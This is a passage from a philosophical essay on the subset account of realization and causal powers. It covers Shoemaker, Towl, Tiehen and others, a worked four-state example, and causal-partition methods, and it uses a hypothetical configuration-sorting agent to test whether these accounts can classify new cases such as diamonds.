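Other philosophers think that properties give things their powers rather than consisting of them. Paul Audi argues that a subset theorist has to say this, because realizers can be more basic than what they realize only if conferring a power is a real relation of determination. But this raises a new exclusion problem. Thirst and a neural state seemed to compete to cause someone's reaching for a glass in the original problem, and now they seem to compete to confer the power to reach. If the neural state already confers that power, the thirst apparently has nothing left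 to confer.

In *Causal powers, realization, and mental causation* (2007), Hofmann agrees with McLaughlin that Shoemaker's realization does not guarantee entailment, so physical properties could realize mental ones without entailing them. He also raises the related "piling problem" that a thing seems to receive the same powers twice, once from each property. Towl replied to the charge of double counting that a single power token belongs to both properties. This may deal with the piling problem, but it leaves open which property the token comes from, which is Audi's problem.

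An agent that only sorts configurations can ignore which property confers the powers. But the idea that properties confer powers threatens Sufficiency more directly, because it treats a property as distinct from its powers. If thirst confers certain powers on people, perhaps something else could confer the same powers on someone who is not thirsty.

Paolini Paoletti tries to tie a property to its causal role without identifying the two. Suppose a neural state has four powers. He asks why only one of their fourteen non-empty proper subsets, say $\{p_1, p_2, p_3\}$, should be the causal role of a higher-level feature. He answers that the feature itself unites these powers into a role, and that the role could not exist without the feature. Having the role then guarantees having the feature. But this doesn't give the agent a test. If it found $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ in a new configuration, it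 would have to know whether the feature united them before it could conclude that it had found the role.

Shoemaker instead tied properties more closely to their powers. In 2007 he had allowed that a property might have different powers under different laws, and he was willing to count the laws as part of the realizer to keep the realizer sufficient for the property. McLaughlin pointed out that laws are not causes or effects, so a property that included them might have no causal profile, in which case it could not realize anything. In *Realization, Powers, and Property Identity* (2011), Shoemaker withdrew the claim that his account of realization was independent of his causal theory of properties. He now argued that if physicalism is true, the properties of macroscopic objects have their causal profiles essentially. On this view, nothing could be hard without having the powers that hardness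 actually gives.

If properties have their causal profiles essentially, the first step of Baysan's reasoning holds. The third step still needs a reason to think that anything with a property's powers has that property, even if it has other powers too. Shoemaker's older view that properties are collections of powers provides such a reason, but anyone who thinks that properties confer powers will reject that view.

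For diamond, the agent can probably rely on Sufficiency without settling this dispute. A full list of diamond's powers would include how it scatters X-rays and what it produces when it burns. Under the actual laws, hardly anything could match that list without consisting of carbon atoms in diamond's lattice. But the evidence for this comes from chemistry and doesn't carry over to every category someone might value.

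### Is the realized property just another physical property?

Morris (2011), in *Subset Realization and Physical Identification*, considers whether pain is itself physical if all of its powers are among the powers of a physical state. Shoemaker and Wilson distinguish realized properties from their realizers with the example of Alice, a pigeon trained to peck at scarlet things but not at other shades of red. Scarlet has the power to make Alice peck and red does not, so they are different properties. Likewise, pain is a different property from C-fibre firing if the firing has powers that pain lacks.

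But this shows only that pain differs from each of its realizers. It might still be identical to some other physical property. Morris cites Kim's 1972 observation that systems which differ physically in some respects may be physically alike in others. Having a certain subset of physical powers could be one way of being physically alike.

Shoemaker wrote that a multiply realizable property is arguably identical with the disjunction of its realizers, which is the property of having at least one of them. McLaughlin concludes that Shoemaker was a type physicalist after all, since Shoemaker counts a disjunction of physical properties as a physical property. He also notes that the 2007 definition doesn't support the identification, because if a thing can have a realizer without having the realized property, it can also have the disjunction without having the realized property.

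The answer matters to anyone who wants to be a physicalist without reducing the mental to the physical, but it doesn't change the realizer set, because the formula for $R(M)$ depends only on $M$'s powers. If $M$ has the powers $E$ and $F$, the same configurations pass whether or not we call $M$ physical. Identifying $M$ with the disjunction of its realizers doesn't make Sufficiency easier for the agent to establish either. Every realizer would trivially guarantee the disjunction, but we would have to know which states are realizers before we could specify the disjunction.

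### Beliefs and feelings

Pineda and Vicente doubt that an account in terms of forward-looking powers is about mental properties at all. They argue that a belief's content, or what it represents, makes it the belief it is. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake believes that there is a snake, although a rope caused the belief. The content is roughly what *should* cause the belief. If it were whatever caused the belief on that occasion, mistakes would be impossible.

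Teleological theories explain this "should" by recruitment. A state represents snakes if natural selection, learning or design recruited it to respond to snakes. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that natural selection is sensitive only to effects, so no state can have the biological function of responding to a particular cause. Pineda and Vicente think the objection can be resisted. They note that the rival theories of content, which appeal to functional roles or information, also mention causes. In their view, even a complete list of a state's actual causes and effects would leave out something about its content.

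Suppose that a brain came together by chance, with the same forward-looking causal powers as the brain of a living person. If having those powers suffices for having the person's beliefs, the chance brain has them too. On a teleological theory it has no beliefs, because no process of selection or learning gave its states the function of responding to anything. An agent that wants there to be many well-informed minds would need to know whether such brains have beliefs before deciding whether making them would serve its goal. If it uses the subset test, it is assuming that they do.

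Feelings present a different problem. On one view, which McLaughlin described in 2009 as perhaps the leading alternative to physicalism, fundamental laws link brain states to felt qualities, such as the painfulness of pain, but these qualities have no effects. They therefore have no forward-looking powers, so if realization compares only those powers, everything trivially realizes agony, including a diamond. Baysan's version of the subset account requires the realized property to have at least one power. That excludes the diamond, but it also excludes the brain of someone in agony. Neither version would help an agent trying to prevent suffering.

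McLaughlin then modifies the view so that felt qualities have effects, each of which also has a sufficient physical cause. The powers of pain can now be among those of a brain state, even though pain accompanies that state only because of a fundamental law. Suppose that a robot had an internal state with all the same powers, but that no law linked that state to a feeling. The robot would pass the test for pain and feel nothing. Someone who thinks that pain consists entirely of its causal powers will deny that such a robot is possible. But the test can't settle that disagreement, because counting the robot as in pain assumes that pain consists entirely of its causal powers.

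For anyone who values a felt quality for its own sake, or a thing's origin, having the right forward-looking powers is therefore at best a necessary condition. The agent can reject a supposed wedding ring that is too soft to wear, but it needs other evidence before accepting one that isn't. Some philosophers would deny that the condition is even necessary. In *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism*, Tiehen argues that mental tokens have more causal powers than their physical realizers, and defends an account of realization that is in one respect the opposite of the subset account. If he is right, an agent that applied the subset test to minds would also reject genuine realizers.

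## How many sets of microscopic states pass the test?

Even if anything with all of diamond's causal powers is diamond, the agent still has to pick out that set of powers from the many sets that a stone has. A property with five powers, $\{A, B, C, D, E\}$, has 31 non-empty subsets of powers. If $\{A, B, C\}$ defines a further property, it is hard to see why $\{A, B\}$ and $\{B, C\}$ should not. A set of $n$ powers has $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets, so twenty powers would yield more than a million candidate properties.

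Towl makes this objection in his unpublished manuscript *The Subset View of Realization*, though he doesn't count the subsets. He picks two powers of his coffee cup at random, the power to leave a round impression in clay and the power to look ivory. These probably don't come from a single property of the cup. The power to leave a round impression and the power to look cylindrical seem to belong together much better, but both pairs are subsets of the cup's powers, so something other than inclusion has to explain the difference.

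An agent whose programmers had listed diamond's powers could ignore this problem. But programmers are more likely to supply a word, some examples or a formula in an obsolete vocabulary. The agent would then have to work out the list, and any set of powers that all the examples share would fit.

### Salt, sugar and other coincidences

Many philosophers assume that scientific kinds group things by their causal powers. The manuscript quotes both Kim and Fodor in support of this assumption, although they disagreed about whether multiply realized categories are kinds. In a 2010 article in *Philosophia*, Towl allowed that the assumption may be harmless by itself. But he argued that it is unwarranted to go further and equate belonging to a kind with having a property, because things can share causal powers without forming a kind. In the manuscript he calls a class of things a spurious kind if they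 share powers only because unrelated mechanisms happen to have the same effect.

One of his examples is salt and sugar, which are both white crystalline powders that dissolve in water. Salt is a crystal of sodium and chlorine ions, and polar water molecules pull these ions apart. Sugar is a crystal of sucrose molecules. Water forms hydrogen bonds with these molecules and separates them, but each molecule stays intact. Chemists don't recognize a kind called "salt-sugar" whose membership depends on dissolving in water.

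His other example is a holly leaf and a glass bottle that look the same shade of green. Chlorophyll in the leaf absorbs most visible light except green, which the leaf reflects. The glass blocks the other colours and lets green light through.

One might object that salt and sugar belong to different kinds because they differ in many other powers, including those chemists use to tell them apart. On this view, we should expect a kind only where a cluster of powers features repeatedly in our explanations. Towl answers that this restates the problem, since we wanted to know which clusters count. Featuring in explanations isn't enough either, because phlogiston and the ether once featured in many and turned out not to be real kinds.

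The examples are less clear-cut than Towl suggests. The green glass bottle, like the leaf, gets its colour mainly by absorbing light of other colours, so the two share a mechanism if we describe it broadly enough. Salt and sugar both dissolve because the attraction of water molecules overcomes the forces that hold the crystal together, and Towl allows that both may belong to a more general kind, such as crystals. Whether a shared power is a coincidence seems to depend partly on how much detail we include in the mechanism, as it did when philosophers disagreed about steel and aluminium corkscrews.

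Still, spurious kinds can mislead an agent that uses its categories to make predictions. If the white powders it has tasted were sweet but were all sugar, it shouldn't expect the next white powder to be sweet. Kim made this point about jade: if every green sample so far had been jadeite, we could infer nothing from them about the colour of nephrite. But an agent whose only task was to keep a supply of soluble white powder would have no reason to avoid a category that included both salt and sugar.

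### An example with four states

Towl's objection is about collections of powers, but the agent has to choose a set of microscopic states, and it may have far fewer of those to choose from. The following example is an invented illustration and does not come from any of the authors discussed here. Suppose there are only four microscopic states, with these powers:

$$p_1 = \{a, b, c\}, \quad p_2 = \{a, b, d\}, \quad p_3 = \{a, c, d\}, \quad p_4 = \{d, e\}.$$

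A set of states passes the test if its members share at least one power and it contains every state that has all the powers they share. With $S(X)$ for the powers that all the members of $X$ share, $X$ passes if and only if

$$S(X) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad \{\, p : S(X) \subseteq \text{powers}(p) \,\} = X.$$

The sets that pass are exactly the non-empty realizer sets possible on the subset account, as long as every realized property has at least one power. If $X$ is the realizer set of a property $M$, all its members have $M$'s powers. Any state with all the powers they share therefore has $M$'s powers too, so it is in $X$. Conversely, if $X$ passes, it is the realizer set of a property whose powers are $S(X)$.

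The set $\{p_1, p_2\}$ passes, because its members share $a$ and $b$, and no other state has both. The set $\{p_2, p_4\}$ fails. Its members share only $d$, and $p_3$ also has $d$, so there is no reason based on powers to include the first two and leave out $p_3$. The set $\{p_1, p_4\}$ fails because its members have no power in common. Of the fifteen non-empty sets, nine pass and six fail:

| Result | Sets of states |
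|---|---|
| Pass | $\{p_1\}$, $\{p_2\}$, $\{p_3\}$, $\{p_4\}$, $\{p_1, p_2\}$, $\{p_1, p_3\}$, $\{p_2, p_3\}$, $\{p_1, p_2, p_3\}$, $\{p_2, p_3, p_4\}$ |
| Fail by leaving out a state that has all the shared powers | $\{p_2, p_4\}$, $\{p_3, p_4\}$ |
| Fail because the members share no power | $\{p_1, p_4\}$, $\{p_1, p_2, p_4\}$, $\{p_1, p_3, p_4\}$, $\{p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4\}$ |

The five powers have 31 non-empty subsets, but for 16 of these no state has all the powers in the subset. The other 15 produce only nine different realizer sets, because different subsets can select the same states. For example, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{a, b, c\}$ both select $p_1$ alone. Counting subsets of powers therefore exaggerates the agent's difficulty.

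This example uses formal concept analysis, which pairs sets of objects with the attributes they share. Here the objects are states and the attributes are powers. A set of states is closed if it contains every state that has all the powers its members share. The set of all four states, which have no power in common, is closed because there are no other states to include. The empty set is also closed, because no state has all five powers. The example therefore has eleven closed sets, including these two, which the test leaves out.

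The agent can use the test to reject some arbitrary lists. Suppose someone has approved two stones as diamond and refused a third that has every power the first two share. No choice of powers would make the approved stones a realizer set, so the list needs either correction or a justification other than causal powers.

However, the test can be very weak. Suppose that each of four states lacks one power that the other three have, and that all four share a fifth power. Then all fifteen sets pass. Recognizing additional powers can also make a failed set pass. If $p_2$ and $p_4$ turned out to have a further power that $p_3$ lacked, $\{p_2, p_4\}$ would pass. It never makes a passing set fail, because any outsider that already lacked one of the shared powers still lacks it. An agent that describes powers more finely as its physics improves may therefore find that fewer and fewer sets fail.

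### Disjunctive properties

Any set of states has a matching disjunctive description, such as "in $p_1$ or $p_4$", so if every such description named a property, all fifteen sets would correspond to properties. *The Subset View of Realization* quotes a passage in which Kim conceded that some disjunctive phrases name respectable kinds, as "African emerald or non-African emerald" is just a long name for emerald. He objected only to disjunctions of things that lack the similarity we expect within a kind.

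Lenny Clapp proposed in *Disjunctive Properties* (2001) that the relevant similarity consists in shared causal powers. A disjunction is a genuine property if the disjuncts have powers in common, and its powers are the ones they share. The disjunction of $p_1$ and $p_2$ would then be a property with the powers $a$ and $b$, whereas "in $p_1$ or $p_4$" would not express a property. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shoemaker also thought that only some disjunctions of properties are properties.

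Clapp's proposal helps with a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* raises for identifying red with the disjunction of its shades. An instance of a disjunction seems to be just an instance of one of the disjuncts. An instance of red would then be an instance of scarlet, say, and would have all of scarlet's powers, including the power to make Alice the pigeon peck, which red was supposed to lack. If a disjunctive property has only the powers that its disjuncts share, red does lack that power, but an instance of red can then no longer simply be an instance of scarlet.

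But sharing a power is a weaker requirement than passing the test. The states $p_2$ and $p_4$ share $d$, so their disjunction qualifies as a property with the power $d$. On the subset account, $p_3$ also realizes this property, although it is not one of the disjuncts. The description "in $p_2$ or $p_4$" and the property therefore apply to different things. To make them coincide, we must also require that no other state has all the shared powers.

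Neither requirement excludes spurious kinds. Salt and sugar share the power to dissolve, so their disjunction counts as a property if sharing a power is enough. If the test also requires a complete set, salt and sugar may fail because other soluble white powders have everything the two share. But the larger set that includes those powders passes, even though its members dissolve by mechanisms no more closely related than those of salt and sugar.

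### Do only fully determinate properties exist?

Carl Gillett, who developed the dimensioned account, and Bradley Rives argued in 2005 that only fully determinate properties exist, which would reduce the number of properties much more drastically. A fully determinate property, such as having a mass of exactly 2.5 grams, has no more specific versions. Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates, because being scarlet is a specific way of being red. The distinction is relative, since red is itself a determinate of colour.

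They argue from economy that we should posit only as many properties as we need to explain the powers of individual things. A ball's exact shade already gives it every power that being red would give it, so being red would add nothing. Gualtiero Piccinini's *Do Determinables Exist?*, a blog post on their paper, reports that they applied the argument both to theories on which properties are causal powers and to theories on which properties are the basis of those powers. They also rejected the subset account, because they thought it still counts the shared powers twice.

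Piccinini replied that it counts them only once, since we are considering the determinate if we consider all of the relevant powers and the determinable if we consider only some of them. Rives's answer appears in a second post, *Do Determinables Exist? (2)* (2006). He pointed out that fully determinate properties account for all of an object's powers and determinables don't, and insisted that if two distinct properties contribute the same power, the power is overdetermined. Piccinini was not convinced, because he thought the problem could arise only if properties were something more than their powers and determinables were not parts of their determinates.

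Towl gives a different reason to resist arguments of this kind, that they prove too much. We can define $U$ as the property that gives an object exactly the powers it has at a certain moment. The object's mass gives it no power beyond those $U$ gives it, so by the same reasoning mass is superfluous too. Yet an exact mass is just the sort of property that Gillett and Rives wanted to keep. The principle of economy alone gives them no reason to stop at exact masses rather than go on to $U$.

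Determinables also seem to have a place in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fundamental laws appear to relate determinables such as mass and charge, and thermodynamics averages over differences among the particles in a system. Determinables could also explain why two shades of red are alike. These considerations are not decisive, because someone who rejects determinables may explain each in another way, but they show that we use properties to explain more than an object's powers.

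Schroer examines the overdetermination charge more carefully in *Can determinable properties earn their keep?*, and ends up criticizing the subset account rather than defending determinables. In his terms, a determinable earns its keep if it causes effects that its determinates don't also cause. Sophie, another trained pigeon in this literature, pecks at anything red. When she pecks at a scarlet triangle, red and scarlet both have the power to cause her pecking, but Schroer points out that it doesn't follow that both cause it.

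Shoemaker thought that only red causes Sophie to peck, because causes should be proportional to their effects, and scarlet has too many powers that are irrelevant to her pecking. McLaughlin suspected that proportionality is only a guideline for giving good explanations, since too much detail can make an explanation misleading. Schroer concludes that Shoemaker needed an account of what causation is in order to support his claim.

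Schroer therefore considers two general conceptions of causation, using the example of a building that survives any earthquake below 5 on the Richter scale and collapses in any earthquake of 5 or more. An earthquake of 5.4 strikes, and the building collapses.

- **Dependence:** One event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The building would still have collapsed if the earthquake had measured 5.3 or 5.5. The collapse therefore depends on there being an earthquake of at least 5, and not on its being exactly 5.4, so the determinable earns its keep.
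- **Production:** A cause passes something on to its effect, such as energy. The earthquake of exactly 5.4 supplied the energy that brought the building down, and the fact that a weaker one would have been enough does not disqualify it. If the determinable event is a cause as well, the collapse has two causes.

Schroer argues that if causation is dependence, the subset account is not needed to solve the exclusion problem, because an effect can depend on many things at once without their competing. If causation is production, he argues, the problem is real but the account fails to solve it. Schroer thinks that causation is production, so he considers the account a failure.

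He allows that it may have benefits apart from explaining mental causation, and sorting configurations could be one of them. An agent can find out whether a stone can scratch glass without deciding whether its hardness or its exact structure causes the scratching.

The agent's choice would be no easier if Gillett and Rives were right. Microscopically different things can have a mass of exactly 2.5 grams, so even a fully determinate property can have many realizers. An agent could add up the exact masses of all the diamonds without believing in a general property of having mass, but it would still have to know which stones are diamonds.

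### Can a restriction on properties help?

Philosophers have suggested several ways to distinguish genuine properties from arbitrary collections of powers. Each uses something in addition to causal powers. The agent can rely on that addition only if the resulting test classifies new cases without presupposing their classification or depending on labels.

The simplest proposal is to bar conjunctive properties. Shoemaker's clause about conjunctions was narrower, since it only prevented the property of being red and square from realizing red. A broader rule could reject any property that merely combines others, which would exclude the cup's being round and ivory. This rule adds the claim that some properties consist of others. If the agent identifies such properties by looking for "and" in a description, its verdicts depend on labels, because anyone can invent a single word for "round and ivory".

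The agent could instead treat every collection of two or more powers as a conjunction. This rule meets all three conditions. In the example with four states it leaves five of the nine sets, namely the ones that a single power selects:

$$a: \{p_1, p_2, p_3\}, \quad b: \{p_1, p_2\}, \quad c: \{p_1, p_3\}, \quad d: \{p_2, p_3, p_4\}, \quad e: \{p_4\}.$$

But it is far too strict, because diamond would be a property only if a single power belonged to all diamonds and to nothing else. A rule that kept diamond and excluded "round and ivory" would have to distinguish powers that belong together from powers that don't, and an agent that could already do that wouldn't need the rule.

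Another suggestion is to let the sciences determine what properties there are. Towl thinks this is broadly correct, but he points out that we then can't also say that causal powers alone individuate properties, because scientists use some collections of powers and ignore others. This suggestion adds scientists' actual classifications, which need not depend only on powers. Biologists, for example, classify species and traits partly by their history.

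This works well for diamond, because chemists have a definition that applies to stones nobody has yet made, and the agent can apply it without first deciding which of them are diamond. It doesn't work for wedding rings, because no science defines what makes something the ring that a couple exchanged. It is also unclear whose science the agent should follow. If its physics is better than its designers', it might defer to its own classification, but it may have adopted those categories only because they make calculation easier. Its verdicts could then change when its notation does, which would violate the condition on labels.

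Towl's own proposal is to look for powers that tend to occur together, so that finding one is good evidence for the others. If something looks spherical, we can expect it to roll down a slope and leave a round impression in clay. The association need not be perfect, but a tighter one is better evidence for a single underlying property. The proposal adds facts about frequency to facts about powers, without presupposing which collections are properties. It also meets the condition on labels, because frequencies stay the same when we rename things.

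New cases are the difficulty, because an agent that builds things can change the frequencies. In the example with four states, suppose that 90 things are in $p_1$, nine are in $p_2$ and one is in $p_3$. Of the 100 things with power $a$, 99 also have $b$, so the two powers look like a close cluster. If the agent then builds 900 more things in $p_3$, only about one in ten of the things with $a$ will have $b$. The things that already existed have the same powers as before, but $a$ and $b$ no longer look like the powers of one property. Using the frequencies from before the agent began building would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the date and the population.

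Even a stable association can be a coincidence. In a kitchen that contained only salt, sugar and black pepper, being white and being soluble would always go together. Towl therefore suggests also requiring that something explain why the things share their powers, which could be a common internal property or a common process. He takes some examples from Gene Witmer, who notes that a company's refrigerators and phones may all sell well although they have little in common physically. If so, the fact that the same company made them explains their success, and we can reasonably expect its next product to sell.

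Towl also mentions the wings of different bird species, which have similar powers because of natural selection and the laws of aerodynamics, and neural networks that people have trained to do the same task. Two such networks may differ in the number and arrangement of their connections, but their similar powers are not a coincidence. He calls this only a sketch of a solution.

If the test requires an explanation, it depends on facts about origins or mechanisms as well as powers. This could be an advantage for categories that depend on history, such as banknotes. The requirement also seems independent of labels. It is harder to apply to a configuration that nobody has made, because no process has produced it. The agent could ask how it would produce the configuration, but then the same arrangement of atoms might qualify if made in one way and not in another. For diamond, the agent can avoid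 this problem by relying on the lattice, which explains the powers that mined and laboratory-grown stones share.

A more serious problem is that salt and sugar also seem to meet the requirement. People get salt by evaporating brine, and sugar by boiling down cane juice until crystals form. Both are left behind when water evaporates, which helps to explain why both dissolve when water is added. Towl could reply that evaporation is too general to count as one process, but natural selection is at least as general, and he lets natural selection unify the wings of different birds. To apply the requirement, the agent would have to know how similar two processes must be to count as the same.

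## When do two different states have the same causal power?

If someone drags two diamonds across identical panes of glass, each leaves a scratch, but the scratches differ because each stone pushes different atoms aside by different distances. If we describe the stones' powers in full microscopic detail, each has the power to produce a different pattern of displaced atoms, so they don't share a power. If we say only that each can leave a mark on a surface, they share that power, but pencils and chalk have it too.

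Whether two states have the same power therefore depends on how finely we describe effects. Let $f(s)$ be the complete result of putting a state $s$ through some test, and let $g$ be a way of describing results. Relative to that test and that description, $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same power if and only if

$$g(f(s_1)) = g(f(s_2)).$$

This hardly ever holds for two different states if $g$ records every detail, and it always holds if $g$ gives every result the same description. None of the papers discussed here uses this formula, but each account of realization needs something like $g$. The subset account compares lists of powers, the role-filling account specifies typical effects, and the dimensioned account refers to the powers that make something an instance of a property.

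According to Pineda and Vicente, Shoemaker thought that the realizers of a mental property have different but overlapping causal profiles. If we distinguish causal powers as finely as possible, those profiles might not overlap at all. Pain would then have only one realizer, and no two diamonds would belong to the same category.

A subset theorist can answer that things have powers at every level of detail. A stone that can produce one exact pattern of displaced atoms can thereby produce a scratch, and so can a stone that produces a different pattern. The two stones therefore share the more general power to scratch. This answers the worry that realizers have nothing in common, but it also means that almost any two objects share some powers, so someone still has to say which general powers belong on diamond's list.

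### Effects described in higher-level words

In Towl's example, the powers of pain include making people avoid whatever is hurting them. A person who pulls a hand off a stove, a snail that withdraws into its shell and a patient who cancels a dental appointment are all avoiding something, but what they do has very little in common physically. If these actions all count as avoidance because pain causes them, we have to recognize pain before we can recognize avoidance, which makes the test for pain circular.

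A purely physical definition of avoidance would remove the circularity but give odd results. If avoidance is a certain contraction of the arm muscles, snails never avoid anything, while a person avoids something whenever a doctor makes the arm twitch with an electrode. Moving away from a source of damage is a better definition because it covers both the snail and the hand. But it also covers a scrap of paper carried up from a fire by hot air, and it leaves out the patient, who may be sitting at home.

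Lewis's method of defining terms together helps here because it lets the definitions of pain and avoidance refer to each other, but it requires other words whose meanings are already fixed. The problem is milder for diamond, since people can recognize glass and scratches without knowing anything about diamond. Still, an agent whose new model contains only particles has to find the glass in that model before it can work out what scratches the glass.

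Kim thought the subset account was circular in a different way. Gualtiero Piccinini asked him by email whether the account escapes Kim's argument that higher-level properties either reduce to lower-level ones or cause nothing, and published the answer in *Kim vs. the Subset View of Higher Level Properties*, a post on the Brains blog. Kim replied that the account tries to solve a substantive problem by definition. To show that a physical property realizes a mental one, we would have to show that the mental property has some of the physical property's powers to cause physical events, but whether mental properties have any such powers was the original question.

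In a comment on the post, Alex Skiles called this a little unfair. In his view, Shoemaker and Wilson were trying to show only that *if* mental things have physical effects, those effects are not systematically overdetermined. This seems right. Kim's circle is also less of a problem for an agent sorting stones, because the agent can find out whether a configuration scratches glass without first deciding whether it is diamond.

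Skiles's own complaint, which is more relevant here, was that defenders of the subset account have said little about what it takes for two distinct properties to have the same causal power. He expected any good analysis to allow distinct properties to share some powers, but thought it an article of faith that it would do so in the cases that matter. Bennett's related question about how to individuate power tokens concerns a property and its realizer in a single object, so answering it would not settle when two stones have powers of the same type.

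### Do pains have more powers than their realizers?

*How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism* returns to Kim's argument for splitting pain into several kinds, which Tiehen calls the causal heterogeneity problem. Suppose two brain states, $P_1$ and $P_2$, realize pain, but only $P_2$ can cause loss of sleep. If each pain inherits all its realizer's powers, then some pains can cause loss of sleep and others can't, so pain is not a single natural kind.

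The subset theorist's best reply is that a pain inherits only some of its realizer's powers, as Kim himself sometimes allowed. The power to cause loss of sleep then belongs to $P_2$ and not to pain, and all pains are alike in the powers that remain. In *The Subset View of Realization*, Towl imagines a second realizer of pain, D-fibre firing. We can't infer the receptor structure of D-fibres by studying C-fibres, but he points out that we can ignore such details because they fall outside the shared subset.

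This reply blocks Kim's argument as long as some powers remain. But C-fibres and D-fibres will probably produce slightly different winces. They share the power to cause wincing only if "wincing" covers both, so the reply depends on someone having already chosen a suitable grain for classifying effects.

Tiehen takes the opposite view, that pains have *more* powers than their realizers. On his view, every pain has the power to cause loss of sleep if $P_2$ realizes it. Even pains that $P_1$ realizes have this conditional power, although they are in no position to exercise it. He compares them to electrons, all of which can annihilate a positron on collision, though few ever meet one. He argues that belonging to a kind depends on which powers things have, not on which ones they exercise.

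Tiehen says this even though he also thinks that each particular pain is identical with its physical realizer, which seems to imply that they have the same powers. His answer uses counterpart theory, on which each thing exists in only one possible world, and what could have happened to it depends on what happens to its counterparts, which are similar things in other worlds. A $P_2$ state in another world may resemble my pain enough mentally to count as its counterpart when we call my pain a pain, but it is too different physically to count when we call my pain a $P_1$ state. So it is true that my pain could cause loss of sleep if $P_2$ realized it, but not that my $P_1$ state could do so, even though "my pain" and "my $P_1$ state" name one thing.

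An obvious objection is that this reasoning would let any two things share a causal power. Tiehen illustrates it with "applegators", a class that contains all apples and all alligators. By the same reasoning, every applegator has the power to eat a human being, even an apple, though an apple could exercise that power only if an alligator realized it. Tiehen answers that only natural kinds have causal powers, and that pain is a natural kind but being an applegator is not. His evidence is that psychology studies pain successfully, while no science studies applegators. He doesn't analyze what makes something a natural kind, beyond saying that pains resemble one another enough and applegators don't.

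This may be an adequate reply to Kim, because Tiehen only needs to show that differences among realizers don't force us to give up a kind we already accept. But an agent can't use it to decide which configurations are diamond. The agent would have to know that diamond is a natural kind before it could attribute any powers to diamond, and it would have to know which realizers diamond has before it could say what a stone would do with a different realizer.

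### Grouping states by what they would bring about

Researchers can compare states more exactly with a causal model, which consists of variables and equations that specify how each variable depends on others. An intervention sets a variable's value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves the other equations unchanged. To compare two states, researchers can set a system to each in turn and check whether the results differ.

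Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, use this idea to group microscopic states. Let $i_1$ and $i_2$ be two states of the cause, let $j$ range over all the states of the effect, and let $\text{man}(i)$ mean that someone has manipulated the cause into state $i$. The two states belong to the same causal class if and only if

$$P(j \mid \text{man}(i_1)) = P(j \mid \text{man}(i_2)) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

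Sorting all the states this way produces what they call the fundamental causal partition. They also sort the effects, putting two in the same class if every manipulation of the cause makes them equally likely.

The definition's reference to manipulation matters because observing a state can be misleading. Suppose a workshop has equal numbers of soft and tough panes, and any diamond scratches a soft pane every time and a tough one 40% of the time. The workers use clear diamonds on 90% of the soft panes and brown diamonds on the rest, and do the reverse with the tough panes. An observer will find that clear diamonds leave a scratch in 94% of trials and brown ones in 46%. But if an experimenter chooses the diamond without regard to the pane, both kinds leave a scratch in 70% of trials, so they belong to the same causal class. These numbers are invented, but *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014)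 contains an abstract case with the same structure, in which two states predict different outcomes although manipulating one into the other would make no difference.

Chalupka and colleagues tried their method on a simulated experiment in which images caused activity in 100 neurons. A horizontal bar in the image made half of the neurons fire together in a pulse with probability 0.8. A vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a 30-hertz rhythm, also with probability 0.8. The image didn't affect the other neurons, which fired in a separate rhythm half the time. The algorithm received 10,000 noisy images and the responses to them, with the neurons in shuffled order and no information about bars. It correctly sorted the images into four classes, by whether they contained a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. It also found the four corresponding classes of response, which didn't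 depend on the rhythm of the unaffected neurons.

This suggests a way out of the circle about avoidance. The algorithm grouped patterns of firing by what made them likely, so nobody had to specify which patterns counted as a pulse. In principle, an agent could group bodily movements in the same way and might find that one group roughly corresponds to avoidance. The method also satisfies the condition on labels, since renaming the states doesn't change the probabilities.

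However, the result depends on which effects the researchers measure. In the simulation they recorded a running average of the neurons' activity over ten milliseconds, which discards much of the detail. If they had instead recorded the complete later state of everything, and classical mechanics were true, every state would have a unique effect and form a class by itself, because two different complete states never develop into the same later state under those laws. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016), which applies the method to climate data, acknowledges that the definitions give no reason in advance to expect groups of more than one state to be common. The grain problem therefore remains, but it now concerns the choice of outcome variables rather than the description of powers.

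### Having the same effects and sharing some powers

Even with suitable outcomes, the causal partition uses a different criterion from the subset account. Two states belong to the same causal class only if *all* their measured effects are equally likely. On the subset account, a realizer must have all the powers of the property it realizes, but it may also have others.

The earlier example with four microscopic states shows the difference. Their powers were

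$$p_1 = \{a, b, c\}, \quad p_2 = \{a, b, d\}, \quad p_3 = \{a, c, d\}, \quad p_4 = \{d, e\}.$$

Suppose we treat each power as an outcome that either occurs or doesn't when someone tests for it. If we measure all five outcomes, no two states behave alike, so each forms its own class. If we measure only $a$ and $b$, then $p_1$ and $p_2$ fall into one class, because both produce both outcomes. The state $p_3$ produces only $a$ and $p_4$ produces neither, so each stays in its own class.

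The class $\{p_1, p_2\}$ is also the realizer set of a property whose powers are $a$ and $b$. More generally, if powers are all-or-nothing and we measure exactly the powers of a property $M$, the states that have all of them form a single class, which is $R(M)$. The causal partition can therefore pick out the same realizers as the subset account, but only after someone has listed the property's powers. Measuring more outcomes would separate realizers that differ in ways irrelevant to $M$.

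Causal classes also never overlap, whereas realizer sets often do. In the example, $\{p_1, p_2\}$ and $\{p_1, p_3\}$ are both realizer sets. One partition can't have a class for diamonds and a class for blue things, because some diamonds are blue and some are not. An agent that cares about both would need a separate set of outcomes for each.

Comparing effects can also group things for the wrong reasons. Tiehen discusses the philosopher C. B. Martin's example of a dead wire attached to a device that makes it live the moment a conductor touches it. If we measure only whether current flows on contact, this wire belongs to the same class as a live one. Measuring the state of the device, or of the wire just before contact, would separate them, but we would do that only if we already thought the difference mattered.

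### When one causal model is an abstraction of another

The causal partition groups the states of one cause, whereas Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, ask when an entire model with coarse variables is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. In one of their examples, the detailed model records how each of 99 voters votes, and a campaign can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters belong to three groups of 33, and members of the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The coarser model records only each group's total and which side wins.

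Let $\tau$ be the function that turns a detailed state into a coarse one, for example by adding up the votes in each group. The models must agree about the effects of interventions. If we intervene in the detailed model and then summarize the result, we should get the same answer as if we translate the intervention into the coarse model and work out the result there. In symbols,

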